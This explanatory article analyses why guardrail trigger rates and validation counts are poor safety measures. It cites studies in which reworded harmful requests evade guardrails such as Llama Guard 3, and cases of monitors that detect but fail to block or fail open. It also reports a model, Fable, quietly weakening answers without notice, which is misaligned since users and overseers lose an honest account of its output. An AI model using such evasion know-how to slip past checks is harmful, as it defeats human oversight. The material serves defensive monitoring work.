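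The reversal affects how to read the launch figures. Anthropic had written that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. That figure presumably included sessions in which Fable had quietly weakened its answers, since those involved no fallback. After the change, the same requests would count as fallbacks, so the fallback rate would rise slightly even though Anthropic was interfering no more often and was being more open about it.

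Silent interventions also remove a source of evidence. A user who sees a notice can complain about a mistaken trigger, as Lee and Unutmaz did, but a user who gets a poor answer without one will probably blame the model.

### Fallbacks in benchmark scores

Guardrail triggers also found their way into measurements of how capable Fable is. Suppose Fable could solve 80% of the tasks in a test, Opus could solve 60%, and the guardrail fires on 5% of tasks regardless of difficulty. If Opus takes over those tasks, the score is 79%. If the evaluator counts them as failures, it is 76%. If the evaluator leaves them out, it is 80%.

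What happened to a flagged prompt depended on how the evaluator connected to the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts automatically, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Most evaluators used the API, where flagged prompts produced a refusal unless they turned on a fallback.

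This problem affects Anthropic's own comparisons. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic scored Fable 5 zero on every task where a safeguard intervened, but let Opus complete such tasks for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 scored 17.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. Part of that improvement may come from how triggers were handled, and Anthropic acknowledges that the interventions probably lowered both models' scores.

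Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of both ordinary and security-related programming work, shows more clearly how much the safeguards lowered performance, because Anthropic published scores for both versions of the 5.1 model. Mythos 5.1, which has the more permissive safeguards, scored 60.9%, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Some of the gap could be chance. If the safeguards caused all of it, they kept Fable from solving about one in twelve of the tasks that Mythos solved.

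## Experiments in which harmful content changes form

Fable's trigger rate moved mostly because Anthropic changed the guardrail. Several research groups have instead kept the guardrail fixed and changed the harmful content. They use labelled examples, so they can count misses directly.

### A flagging rate that barely moved

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on older comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of comments from news sites. They set some of the older comments aside as a reference batch and chose a threshold meant to catch at least 85% of the toxic ones. Then they ran the unchanged classifier on 6,500 comments from 2017 and compared the two batches using seven measurements, each with its own alarm.

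General text drift measures how differently the two batches use short strings of characters, with 0 meaning no difference. Uncertainty rises when more comments get a toxicity score close to 50%. The average toxicity score and the share of comments flagged also come directly from the classifier, and the share flagged is its trigger rate per comment. Two measurements use human ratings to track identity attacks, which target people for belonging to a group. The last measurement is the share of all comments that are toxic but that the classifier doesn't flag.

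| Measurement | Needs human labels | Change in 2017 | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text drift | No | 0.0775 | No |
| Uncertainty | No | +0.0065 | No |
| Average toxicity score | No | −0.0007 | No |
| Share of comments flagged | No | −0.11 points | No |
| Share of comments with identity attacks | Yes | +3.25 points | Yes |
| Average identity-attack rating | Yes | +0.0313 | Yes |
| Toxic comments missed, as a share of all comments | Yes | +1.23 points | Yes |

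All three alarms that went off depend on human labels. The four measurements an operator could calculate from live traffic alone showed nothing unusual. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that labels may not be available immediately in a live service, and suggest delayed reviews or disagreements between models as substitutes.

The flagging rate barely changed because the extra misses and extra false alarms nearly cancelled out. In a batch of 6,500, a rise of 1.23 points means about 80 more missed comments, but the classifier flagged only about 7 fewer in total. The paper's figures imply that half the 2017 comments were toxic and that the classifier caught 84.5% of them. If the reference batch was also half toxic, the classifier caught about 87% of the toxic comments there, and the 2017 batch had about 80 fewer correct flags and 73 more false alarms.

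An overall rate also can't show one kind of toxicity replacing another. Xin and colleagues sampled toxic and non-toxic comments separately, so the total share of toxic comments probably stayed about the same while identity attacks increased. The experiment doesn't show that the news sites were becoming more toxic, and the paper doesn't report how many of the missed comments were identity attacks.

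The threshold for the general drift alarm, 0.30, may have been too high. In a second experiment, Xin and colleagues trained a classifier on one collection and tested it on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech written to be difficult for classifiers. General drift reached only 0.28, even though the share of toxic comments the classifier missed rose by 13.1 percentage points. The share of comments flagged rose by 16.5 percentage points, partly because more than half of DynaHate is hateful. An operator could have taken that increase as a sign that the classifier was catching more, even though it was missing 29% of the hateful comments.

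### The same requests in other words

Other studies test guardrails on the same harmful requests in plain and altered wording. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested four existing guardrails on 1,879 harmful prompts and on 18,790 altered versions, made by changing each prompt in ten ways. Llama Guard 3, an open model from Meta, detected 81.6% of the plain prompts and 57.5% of the altered ones. The detection rate of OpenAI's moderation service fell from 76.6% to 39.2%. Detection varied widely across the ten alterations, and Llama Guard 3 detected fewer than 5% of the prompts for two of them.

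The 2025 survey by Wang and colleagues also tested 13 guardrail set-ups against nine attack methods, with between 100 and 1,000 prompts for each method. It didn't test plain versions of the prompts, so it can't measure how much changing their form lowers detection, but it shows how much detection depends on the attack method. When WildGuard, an open guardrail from the research institute Allen AI, checked user inputs, it detected 100% of the prompts from one method and 2% of those from another. Its detection rate would therefore drop sharply if attackers switched from the first method to the second, even with no change to the guardrail.

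A miss doesn't always lead to harm, because the main model can still refuse. In the same experiment, a guardrail called Prompt Guard let through 60% of the attack prompts on average, but only 16% of all the attacks ended in a seriously harmful answer.

Newer measurements give less reason to rely on the main model's refusals. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested four guardrails on 647 harmful requests from three public test sets, with three wordings of each request. Language models checked that the three wordings asked for the same thing, and human annotators checked a sample. Every guardrail's detection rate varied with the wording. Between the wording a guardrail caught most often and the one it caught least often, the smallest drop was from 76% to 59%, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, and the largest was from 94% to 15%, for Llama Guard 3.

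The wording that guardrails missed most often was also the one the main model answered most often. Karne sent each version of 647 requests eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. Gemma answered 12 of the requests at least once in the wording that guardrails caught most often, and 340 in the wording they caught least often. Across the wordings, 344 requests went from refused to answered. For 297 of these, two graders both rated at least one answer harmful, so the change was not just due to milder questions. The guardrails missed between 153 and 321 of the 344.

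Karne also tested why this happens by changing the internal activity of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard to resemble its response to the wording detected most often. The text of the requests stayed the same, but the share the guardrail flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A similar change calculated entirely from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. The guardrail therefore seems to react to a request's style as well as its purpose, though Karne ran this test on only one guardrail.

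Adding a second guardrail helped little. Karne tested pairs that blocked anything either guardrail flagged, limiting each pair to the same total number of false alarms as a single guardrail. None of these pairs did better than the best single guardrail.

### The trigger rate an operator would see

Karne set each guardrail's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts, so the results are easy to convert into trigger rates. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. Suppose also that all the attackers switch from the most-detected wording to the least-detected one. The guardrail would raise 9,990 false alarms a day both before and after the switch.

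| Guardrail | Detection rate | Trigger rate, by request | Misses per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% → 15% | 1.09% → 1.01% | 60 → 850 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% → 40% | 1.10% → 1.04% | 10 → 600 |
| WildGuard | 99% → 54% | 1.10% → 1.05% | 10 → 460 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% → 59% | 1.08% → 1.06% | 240 → 410 |

With Qwen3Guard, triggers fall by about 5%, from 10,980 to 10,390, while misses increase sixtyfold. The number of requests that get past the guardrail and that Gemma would answer at least once in eight attempts rises from about 5 to about 390 a day. The drop in triggers is larger than chance would normally cause, but the difference between weekdays and weekends could easily hide it.

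A small rise in false alarms would keep the trigger rate level. For Qwen3Guard, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.06% would be enough. This could happen if harmless users also changed how they write. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that, at one threshold, Llama Guard 3 flagged 37% of harmless reworded prompts. At that rate, about 2,200 harmless requests in the new style, or 0.2% of the day's traffic, would offset all the triggers that Llama Guard 3 loses in the table.

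When harmful requests are common, the trigger rate falls sharply instead. If 5% of requests were harmful, the same change in wording would cut Qwen3Guard's trigger rate from 5.9% to 2.95%. A manager might well report that attacks had halved, although the number of harmful requests missed each day would have risen from 500 to 30,000.

These figures come from an extreme case, because real attackers wouldn't all change their wording at once. Karne also tested only single messages in English, and language models wrote most of the alternative wordings.

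### Guardrails that hold up

Detection sometimes declines only slightly as attacks change. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data. Without retraining, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months, a much smaller loss of detection than in the wording experiments. Retraining it every week on its own classifications, with no new human labels, gave an overall detection rate of 99.7%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts.

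This worked because the attacks evolved slowly. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to get around it, which is optimistic for a public service in 2026. They also warned that retraining a detector on its own decisions would fail against a completely new kind of attack, because the detector would label the new attacks as harmless and then be retrained on those wrong labels.

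Some newer guardrails do well on altered prompts without weekly updates. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that its guardrail detected 96.7% of the attacks in WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreak prompts that was not the guardrail's training set. It also flagged 9% of the collection's harmless prompts. But overlapping teams of researchers built WildJailbreak and the training set, so the attacks may not have been very new to the guardrail.

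Yang and colleagues built an improved guardrail that detected 94% of altered prompts, but they had trained it on examples of the same ten alterations. Its combined score for detection and false alarms implies a false-alarm rate of about 1.1%, compared with about 0.1% for Llama Guard 3. If 0.1% of prompts were harmful, replacing Llama Guard 3 with the new guardrail would raise the trigger rate from about 0.2% to 1.2%, and most of the additional triggers would be false alarms.

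Before Karne retrained it, Qwen3Guard caught 24% of a held-out set of requests that Gemma would answer in the least-detected wording. After training on harmful requests in all three wordings, it caught 98%, but it also flagged 16% of harmless requests written in a similar style because it had learned to treat the style itself as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data reduced those false alarms to 1.1%, with detection still at 89%. Detection also improved on 24 other test sets, from 44% to 55% on average. However, the retrained guardrail flagged 9.4% of harmless prompts that contain an alarming word, up from 0.4%.

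### Telling deterrence from evasion

The researchers set the number of harmful items in all these experiments, so the results could not show attackers giving up. On a real service, people may leave after repeated refusals or lose their accounts. If harmful requests in the Qwen3Guard example dropped from 1,000 to 398 a day, with detection still at 99%, the operator would see the same 10,390 daily triggers as after the change in wording, but the guardrail would miss 4 harmful requests a day instead of 600.

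Replaying a fixed labelled test set every night can reveal when a provider has changed a rented classifier. It can also show whether a change in the trigger rate comes from the guardrail or from the traffic. But it can't show whether attackers have left or switched to a new form of attack. The detector in Piet and colleagues' study didn't change, so it would have scored the same on the first month's prompts at any time during the year, even as it missed more of the current ones.

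Category-level rates help locate a change. Suppose one category normally produces 200 of the 10,980 daily triggers and drops to 80. The total falls by 120, which is close to the usual daily chance variation of about 105. Within the category, chance variation is only about 14, so the drop is obvious. Either explanation could still account for the drop. A guardrail also assigns categories only to content it detects, whereas the identity-attack measurements in DriftGuard came from human ratings and included comments that the classifier had missed.

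Once an operator knows which category has changed, fresh red-teaming can test whether new forms get through, and old test sets are a poor substitute for it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten open guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that some guardrails had seen the public prompts during training, though the study can't prove it. The new prompts were also different requests rather than rewordings of the old ones, and the results on them have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

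In Young's study, IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop of any guardrail, from 56.2% to 49.7%. The drop was small mainly because the guardrail was already weak on the public prompts. It also correctly passed only 66% of harmless prompts in the full test. An operator therefore needs to check the detection rate on fresh attacks as well as the size of the drop.

If skilled testers find a new form of harmful content that gets past the guardrail, evasion becomes a plausible explanation for the fall in triggers, but the operator still has to find out whether real users have discovered that form too. If the testers try hard and find nothing, deterrence becomes a more likely explanation.

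User reports can provide evidence of what a guardrail actually missed. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor runs in production. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor identified 15 new threats that the guardrail did not handle properly. It learned of such problems from customers, its own red-teaming, published research and security forums. One bank noticed that the guardrail was letting through requests for help with gambling. On a test set drawn mostly from live traffic, the guardrail caught only 42.6% of such requests.

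If guardrail triggers fall, attackers have more likely left if reports of harm also fall, but some have probably found a way past the guardrail if reports continue. Reports are incomplete because people who got the harmful help they wanted have no reason to complain. Sangfor therefore also searches its traffic for conversations that differ from anything in the guardrail's training data. When at least 30 similar ones accumulate, staff decide whether they show a new kind of harm or a harmless change in what customers ask.

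New threats can raise or lower the trigger rate. For another of Sangfor's 15 threats, the guardrail caught 97.4% of the harmful items but also flagged 66.9% of the harmless ones that looked similar. An operator watching only the number of triggers would have seen it surge and might have assumed that a large attack was under way.

Sangfor retrained the guardrail for most new threats within 16 to 24 hours and closed 14 of the 15 this way. For gambling, detection rose to 98.9% and the false-alarm rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. If 100 of every 1,000 conversations about gambling were harmful, the update would reduce triggers from about 203 to 112 per 1,000 and misses from 57 to 1. The trigger rate would fall by almost half because the guardrail had improved, even though as many people were asking for harmful help as before.

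## Validation failures that fall to zero: enforced formats and disconnected checks

The number of validation failures can drop to zero while the system stays as dangerous as before. This happens when software makes format errors impossible but doesn't change the content, or when a check is still on but no longer receives the material it should inspect.

### Schemas and retries

Programs that use a language model's output usually need it in a fixed layout. A schema is a formal description of that layout. For a restaurant order, it might require a list of items, each with a product code and a whole-number quantity. Schema validation checks whether each output has the required fields and whether those fields hold the right types of value. Many schemas also set length limits.

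When an output fails, many systems return the error message to the model and ask it to try again. Suppose 8% of attempts fail and the system allows two retries. If attempts are independent, a request fails for good only when three attempts in a row fail:

0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.000512

Of 1,000,000 requests, 80,000 (8%) fail on the first attempt and 512 (about 0.05%) still fail after the last. If a model update doubles the first-attempt failure rate to 16%, the final rate rises to only 0.41%, which still looks small. Operators therefore need to report the first-attempt rate, which describes how the model behaves, separately from the final rate, which describes what the next program receives.

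Real attempts are not independent. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models through a three-step task, with a schema for each step and up to three retries. About 24% of first attempts failed, but only 25 of 973 runs (2.6%) never finished, 24 of them from Claude Haiku 4.5. All 475 of that model's first attempts failed because it wrapped its output in formatting marks that the validator rejected. After it saw the error message, 240 of the 475 second attempts passed, and 451 steps eventually succeeded. In the other 24, the same field was too long on all four attempts.

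Retrying fixed none of those 24 steps, about 5% of the steps that had failed at first. If 5% of the first failures in the worked example were also impossible to fix by retrying, the final failure rate would be about 0.45%, nine times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

The failure rate also depends on how strict the rules are. When Verma rechecked 178 stored outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.6 against a schema with higher length limits, failures fell from 28 to 10.

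One fault can also hide another. About half of the outputs wrapped in formatting marks also broke another rule, usually a length limit, but the error message listed only the wrapping. When Verma added examples to Haiku's prompt, wrapping became rarer and the recorded rate of length failures rose from 14.4% to 22.7% of attempts. Including hidden failures, the rate was 37.8% before and 36.9% after. The outputs had apparently not become longer, and the recorded rate rose because the validator was reporting more of the overlong ones.

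Retries can also hide missing information. Suppose a form requires a date of birth and the source document doesn't give one. The model leaves the field empty, the output fails validation, and on the second attempt the model invents a date. The output now passes, so the final failure rate leaves out the failure that showed the date was missing.

### Formats that cannot fail

Constrained decoding prevents format errors instead of correcting them. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and constrained decoding rules out those that would break the format before the software picks one. If the schema requires a whole number, for example, only digits remain. Every finished output therefore obeys the enforced rules, and the failure rate for those rules is zero.

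Verma points out that implementations of constrained decoding support different parts of the schema language and cannot enforce custom checks on whether fields agree, such as whether a stated number of items matches the list. Many systems therefore still validate the output afterwards.

Matching a schema does not guarantee that the content is correct. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested four open models on 300 invented restaurant orders from a menu of seven products. Some orders were simple, while others asked for something unavailable or conflicted with the customer's allergy or diet. Each model handled every order twice, once with the schema only written in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it, making 2,400 calls in total. Li set the correct answers in advance, without using a model.

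An output counted as correct only if it matched the right answer exactly, including the decision to accept or refuse. Li defined an "unsafe acceptance" as the model accepting an order that should not have gone ahead. The table shows the change from using the prompt alone to enforcing the schema, as a share of all orders.

| Model | Format failures | Correct outputs | Unsafe acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
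| GPT-OSS 120B | 0% → 0% | 83.0% → 81.3% | 0.3% → 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% → 0% | 31.3% → 30.7% | 15.0% → 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.3% → 0% | 31.7% → 36.0% | 13.3% → 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.3% → 0% | 0% → 2.0% | 45.0% → 41.7% |

With the schema enforced, all four models have a format failure rate of zero, but their unsafe acceptance rates range from 0% to 42%. For example, Gemma accepted an order for satay noodles from a customer with a peanut allergy, in a correctly formatted response.

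Enforcement made the two smallest models somewhat safer. Llama's unsafe acceptances fell from 40 orders to 25, a drop that chance would not easily explain. But the format failure rate fell from 31.3% to zero, so a team that watched only that rate might have concluded that the problem was solved while 25 unsafe orders were still going through.

The scoring is strict, since an output that leaves out a default size counts as wrong, and Li warns against applying the rates to real restaurants. The four models are also fairly weak by late 2026 standards. The strongest accepted no unsafe orders under the enforced schema, so better models may well avoid most of these mistakes. The format failure rate can't measure that improvement, because it would be zero whether or not the models made the mistakes.

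Stronger models still get many values wrong in harder material. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from encyclopedia passages, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. Across all three kinds of source, GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.3% of its answers and got 79.8% of the individual values right, but it got every value right in only 46.9% of its answers. The best model on each kind of source got 83.0% of values right in the passages, 67.2% in the documents and 23.7% in the transcripts. The scoring understates the models' accuracy because it counts "United States" as wrong where the expected answer is "American".

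### Format errors in payments and commands

A missing field is usually only a nuisance in a chatbot's reply, but it matters for safety when another program acts on the output without a person reading it first, for instance by sending a payment or running a command.

A lenient validator is therefore a risk in itself. Pydantic, the validation software in Verma's study, by default converts values to the expected type where it can and ignores fields that aren't in the schema. Suppose a model prepares a payment and adds a field requiring a manager's approval, but the schema has no such field. Pydantic drops the field, the output passes, and the payment goes out without approval. Li's schema forbids extra fields. A payment schema built that way would have rejected the output and stopped the payment, so the safer system would have recorded more validation failures.

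The schema also needs to include an option for refusal. Li's schema lets the model accept an order, ask for clarification or reject the order for safety reasons. If "accepted" were the only permitted status, constrained decoding would prevent the model from refusing.

Li recommends also checking the order against the menu and the safety rules before anything runs. If that check fails, the system should stop or ask the customer instead of repairing safety-critical fields automatically. The failure rate of this check is much closer to a safety measure than the format failure rate, because a failure usually means the model tried to place an order it should not have.

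The same problem affects what an agent reads. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studied tool responses that look successful but don't answer the request. For example, a catalogue might return a count that ignores one of the agent's search conditions. Agents built on seven open models gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time when they received such responses. Adding a language model as a judge reduced this only to about 70%. The paper's own check reduced it to 1.7%, mostly by getting the agent to say that it couldn't determine the count. The check cannot detect a fault that violates none of its conditions.

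### Checks that lose their evidence

A guardrail reads only certain parts of an application's data. If developers add a new kind of message or store tool calls in a different field, the guardrail can keep running without receiving the content it is supposed to check. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) calls this a monitor-validity failure. It differs from a jailbreak because nobody has to disguise the content, and from an ordinary miss because the detector may be able to recognise it.

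Liao confirmed 18 such failures in 11 software projects for building or testing language-model applications. For each one, Liao ran the same test input through the versions just before and just after a published repair. In 14 cases the fault affected an enforcement step, such as blocking an answer or interrupting a tool call. The other four affected evidence meant for evaluators, safety prompts or logs. Liao sorted the 18 failures into four families.

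| Family | What goes wrong | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The evidence is in a part of the data that the check doesn't read | A tool found a forbidden action inside a message, but the label marking it as pending was on the outer message only, so the tool discarded the violation | 5 |
| Adapter | The check finds a problem, but its result doesn't lead to any action | A text detector found a match and the output went through anyway | 5 |
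| Authority | Two records describe the same event, and the check relies on the wrong one | The text field looked harmless while a separate record held the tool call | 4 |
| Surface | A new kind of input or output bypasses the check | A check for text messages missed images that the software added after it ran | 4 |

The counts don't show how common these failures are, because Liao chose cases that were feasible to reproduce. A random batch of 55 accepted code changes contained none. A later search of 300 recent proposals, 186 of them accepted, led to one more confirmed case and three still under investigation. That suggests a low rate per change, but active projects accept many changes.

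None of the 18 cases documents a check that worked, broke in an update and was later repaired. Liao shows only that the earlier version was broken and the later one was not. A check that has never worked may be harder to spot than one that breaks, because its count is zero from the day it is installed and there is no drop to trigger an alarm.

### A match that blocked nothing

One of the adapter failures was in an NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails detector that searches text for forbidden patterns, such as the format of a password or an account number.

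In Liao's test, the detector found a match in an output and returned a record with "is_match" set to true. Another part of the software then had to convert that record into a decision to block or allow the output. A developer can supply a conversion rule for each detector, but this one had none, so the software used its default.

Under the default rules in NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping*, a plain "false" or a number below 0.5 blocks the output, and any other result allows it. The detector returned a record, so the output went through. A plain "true" would also have gone through, because under the default rules it means that the text is acceptable. The repaired version, documented in NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.regex.actions*, has a translation that blocks the output whenever "is_match" is true. A later release removed the default rules for plain true/false and numeric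 results. NVIDIA listed the removal as a breaking change, meaning that existing code may need rewriting.

The count an operator would have seen depends on whether the system records matches or blocked outputs. Suppose 300 outputs a day match a forbidden pattern. A counter of matches shows 300 both before and after the repair, even though all 300 outputs reached users before it. A counter of blocked outputs shows zero before the repair and 300 after it, and an operator could mistake the increase for a wave of attacks. Keeping both counters would reveal the fault, because a guardrail that is supposed to block would show far more matches than blocked outputs.

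### Inputs that must always trigger

Liao's remedy is to send the system a known input that the guardrail must catch, then check whether the guardrail received it and whether the right action followed. Liao calls this test a canary contract. The input can be as simple as the name of a banned tool or an invented password.

The position of the test input matters more than its wording. To test whether a guardrail reads a new message field, the tester has to put the input only in that field. If the input also appears in a field the guardrail already reads, the guardrail catches it there and the test passes, even if the new field is unprotected.

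Liao compared different kinds of test on five of the faults, found in Invariant, NeMo Guardrails, CrewAI, Haystack and LangChain. The software passed ordinary functional tests in all five cases. Checking only whether the guardrail saw the input was not enough to catch the faults in NeMo Guardrails and Haystack, which lay between detection and action. The full test distinguished the broken version from the repaired one every time, but Liao counted a case as confirmed only if it did. The comparison is good evidence that testers need to check both that the guardrail sees the input and that detection leads to action, but it doesn't measure how many unknown faults this would find.

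Operators can run the same kind of test on a live service, but the test inputs have to follow the same route as customers' requests. A nightly test on a separate copy of the guardrail can detect changes in a rented classifier, but it would miss a disconnected check because the copy can work correctly while the live application ignores the original. Operators can label the test inputs and subtract them from the counts to keep the trigger rate accurate.

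A single test is not enough to detect an intermittent fault. If a check fails on a fifth of requests, one test has an 80% chance of missing the fault, while 20 independent tests have about a 99% chance of detecting it. If the check fails on 1% of requests, the operator needs about 300 tests for a 95% chance. Passing every test shows only that the guardrail is connected and can stop an obvious input.

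### Outages that let everything through or block everything

At 16:31 UTC on October 27, 2026, the internet company Cloudflare reported intermittent failures affecting unsafe-topic detection in a guardrail it runs for customers (*Issues with AI Security for Apps*, 2026). By 16:34 it had identified the problem and was working on a fix, but had not yet given a cause or the share of requests involved.

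Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection* says the detection is meant to recognise prompts about subjects such as violent crime, hate speech and self-harm. *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, by Radwan and Deschamps, describes how it worked at its launch in August 2025. Cloudflare sent each prompt to Llama Guard 3, which returned any unsafe categories it found. If an analysis took longer than two seconds, the system used only the detections that had finished.

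Cloudflare customers can block every prompt when the field "unsafe topic detected" is true. According to Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.unsafe_topic_detected*, this is equivalent to checking that the list of unsafe categories isn't empty. If an analysis fails and leaves the list empty, the prompt would therefore pass as safe. Cloudflare's launch design also didn't store the text of prompts, so customers who kept no copy of their own couldn't check them later.

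Cloudflare has described a milder version of this in another product, its email filter, which lost access to a source of information about senders during the company's large outage on November 18, 2025. Cloudflare (2025) reported that some detections stopped triggering while email delivery continued as usual, and that it observed no critical effect on customers.

A guardrail "fails open" if requests go through when it can't complete its check, and "fails closed" if the system refuses them. Microsoft's content filter fails open, according to the company's *Content filtering overview*. If the filter is down or too slow, the request finishes without filtering and returns the usual success code. The customer's software has to check the response for an error message to detect that the filter did not run.

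These settings have opposite effects on the trigger rate. The table uses the service from the earlier examples, which receives 41,667 requests an hour, about 42 of them harmful. In this example, every refusal counts as a trigger and failed checks stay in the denominator.

| State of the guardrail | Trigger rate, by request | Harmful requests let through per hour | Harmless requests refused per hour |
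|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0.59% | 4 | 208 |
| Fails on a tenth of requests, open | 0.53% | 8 | 187 |
| Fails on a tenth of requests, closed | 10.5% | 4 | 4,350 |
| Fails on all requests, open | 0% | 42 | 0 |
| Fails on all requests, closed | 100% | 0 | 41,625 |

A complete outage is easy to spot if someone is watching, whether the check fails open or closed. An intermittent outage that fails closed is also obvious, although an operator could mistake the surge in triggers for an attack. An intermittent outage that fails open is hard to spot, because triggers barely drop even though harmful requests get through at nearly twice the usual rate.

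Most of this confusion would go away if systems separately counted policy matches, failed checks that led to a refusal, and failed checks that let a request through. API7's software, which routes traffic between applications and AI models, records all three. But API7's *Guardrail Behavior* warns that the software's timing metric labels both policy matches and failed-check refusals as "blocked", so operators have to split the figure by type of error to tell them apart.

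API7 also changed its default from failing open to failing closed in version 0.11.0. For operators who had left that setting blank, an outage would lower the block rate before the upgrade and raise it afterward. Failing closed is probably the better default where a miss could be serious, and it has the practical advantage that refused customers will complain.

Error counts still leave out requests that no guardrail was set to check. API7's guardrails never screen uploaded files, and the logs don't show that the files were skipped. A guardrail attached to one model doesn't run on requests addressed to a group that includes that model. An update also stopped API7's guardrails from scanning the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which they had scanned on three routes, so a rule no longer blocks a term that appears only in that reasoning. The trigger rate can fall after such an update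 without any failed checks, and testing each route with content known to trigger the guardrail is the most direct way to find out why.

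## Sampling what got through: Meta, YouTube and OpenAI

Test inputs can show that a guardrail is connected, but not how much harmful material real users encounter. Large online services estimate that by sampling views at random, regardless of what their filters flagged, and having people label the content. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published such estimates for years, including for a period in 2025 when it deliberately made its filters remove less.

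### Meta's sample of views

Meta's *Prevalence metric* describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. Meta counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen. Reviewers read the whole post behind each view in a sample and label whether it breaks a given rule. The violating share of the sample is the estimate for all views. Meta publishes a range to allow for sampling error, so "0.18% to 0.20%" for nudity means about 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views showed nudity that breaks the rules.

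Meta samples views instead of posts because one post may reach nobody and another a million people. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) compares this to air-quality monitoring, where regulators measure the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe. The method assumes harm is proportional to views. That is reasonable for gore in a public feed, but less so for a threat that matters mainly to the person it names.

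Meta's "prevalence" is narrower than the prevalence *p* in the trigger-rate equation, because posts that a filter removes before anyone sees them have no views and so don't count. For a guardrail, the closest equivalent is the share of traffic that is harmful and gets through, *p*·(1 − *d*). In the first worked example, that share rose from 0.01% to 0.07% when the attackers changed the form of their requests, and a large enough random sample of delivered answers would have shown the rise.

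### Removals and the proactive rate

Meta also reports how much content it acted on and its "proactive rate", which its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines as the share of that content the company found before any user reported it. For hate speech, the rate rose from 23.6% when Meta began publishing it to over 97% by late 2021, according to Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021). The company warned in the same post that the rate doesn't show what Meta misses.

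This is because the denominator includes only content that Meta acted on. Suppose users publish 1,000,000 violating posts, the filters find 97,000 of them and users report another 3,000. The proactive rate is 97%, but 900,000 violating posts are still up. If users then stop reporting, the proactive rate rises to 100% and 903,000 posts stay up.

YouTube's 2021 announcement, *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*, claimed that automated flagging detected 94% of all violating content on the site. The 94% is most likely a share of the videos YouTube removed rather than a true detection rate, since the company had no complete list of violating videos to compare them with.

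Removal counts are no better as a guide to what viewers see. YouTube originally counted 8.3 million videos removed in the last quarter of 2017, though Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* says this mistakenly included some copyright removals. In the first quarter of 2021, YouTube removed nearly 9.6 million. But between the last quarters of 2017 and 2020, the share of views that went to violating videos fell by more than 70%, to between 0.16% and 0.18%.

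### How YouTube chooses what to label

YouTube calls its estimate the violative view rate. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) explains how the company calculates it. Google paid for the review, and Barnett, a statistician at MIT, saw internal descriptions of the method but not the underlying data.

A classifier scores videos by how likely they are to break the rules. YouTube sorts views into four groups by score, plus a fifth for unscored videos, and draws a random sample from each. Trained reviewers label the sampled videos. YouTube then weights each group's result by its share of all views and adds the results. This method, called stratified sampling, lets the company review more videos from risky groups without inflating the estimate.

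Barnett illustrates the method with an invented population in which 0.20% of views are violating and YouTube labels 4,000 views a day. The last column follows from the other figures.

| Group | Share of all views | Violating share | Views labelled | Violations expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.50% | 828 | 4.1 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1.0% | 584 | 5.8 |
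| High risk | 1% | 5.0% | 256 | 12.8 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 |

Reviewers find about 24 violations a day this way, compared with 8 in a simple random sample of the same size. The standard error of the daily estimate is 0.054 percentage points, and a simple random sample would need nearly 7,000 labels to match it. Over a 91-day quarter, the margin of error is about 0.011 percentage points, close to the 0.010 that YouTube reported at the time.

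Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lowest-risk group, where each labelled view represents many others. One more violation found there raises the day's estimate by 0.038 points, almost a fifth of the true rate, compared with 0.004 points in the high-risk group.

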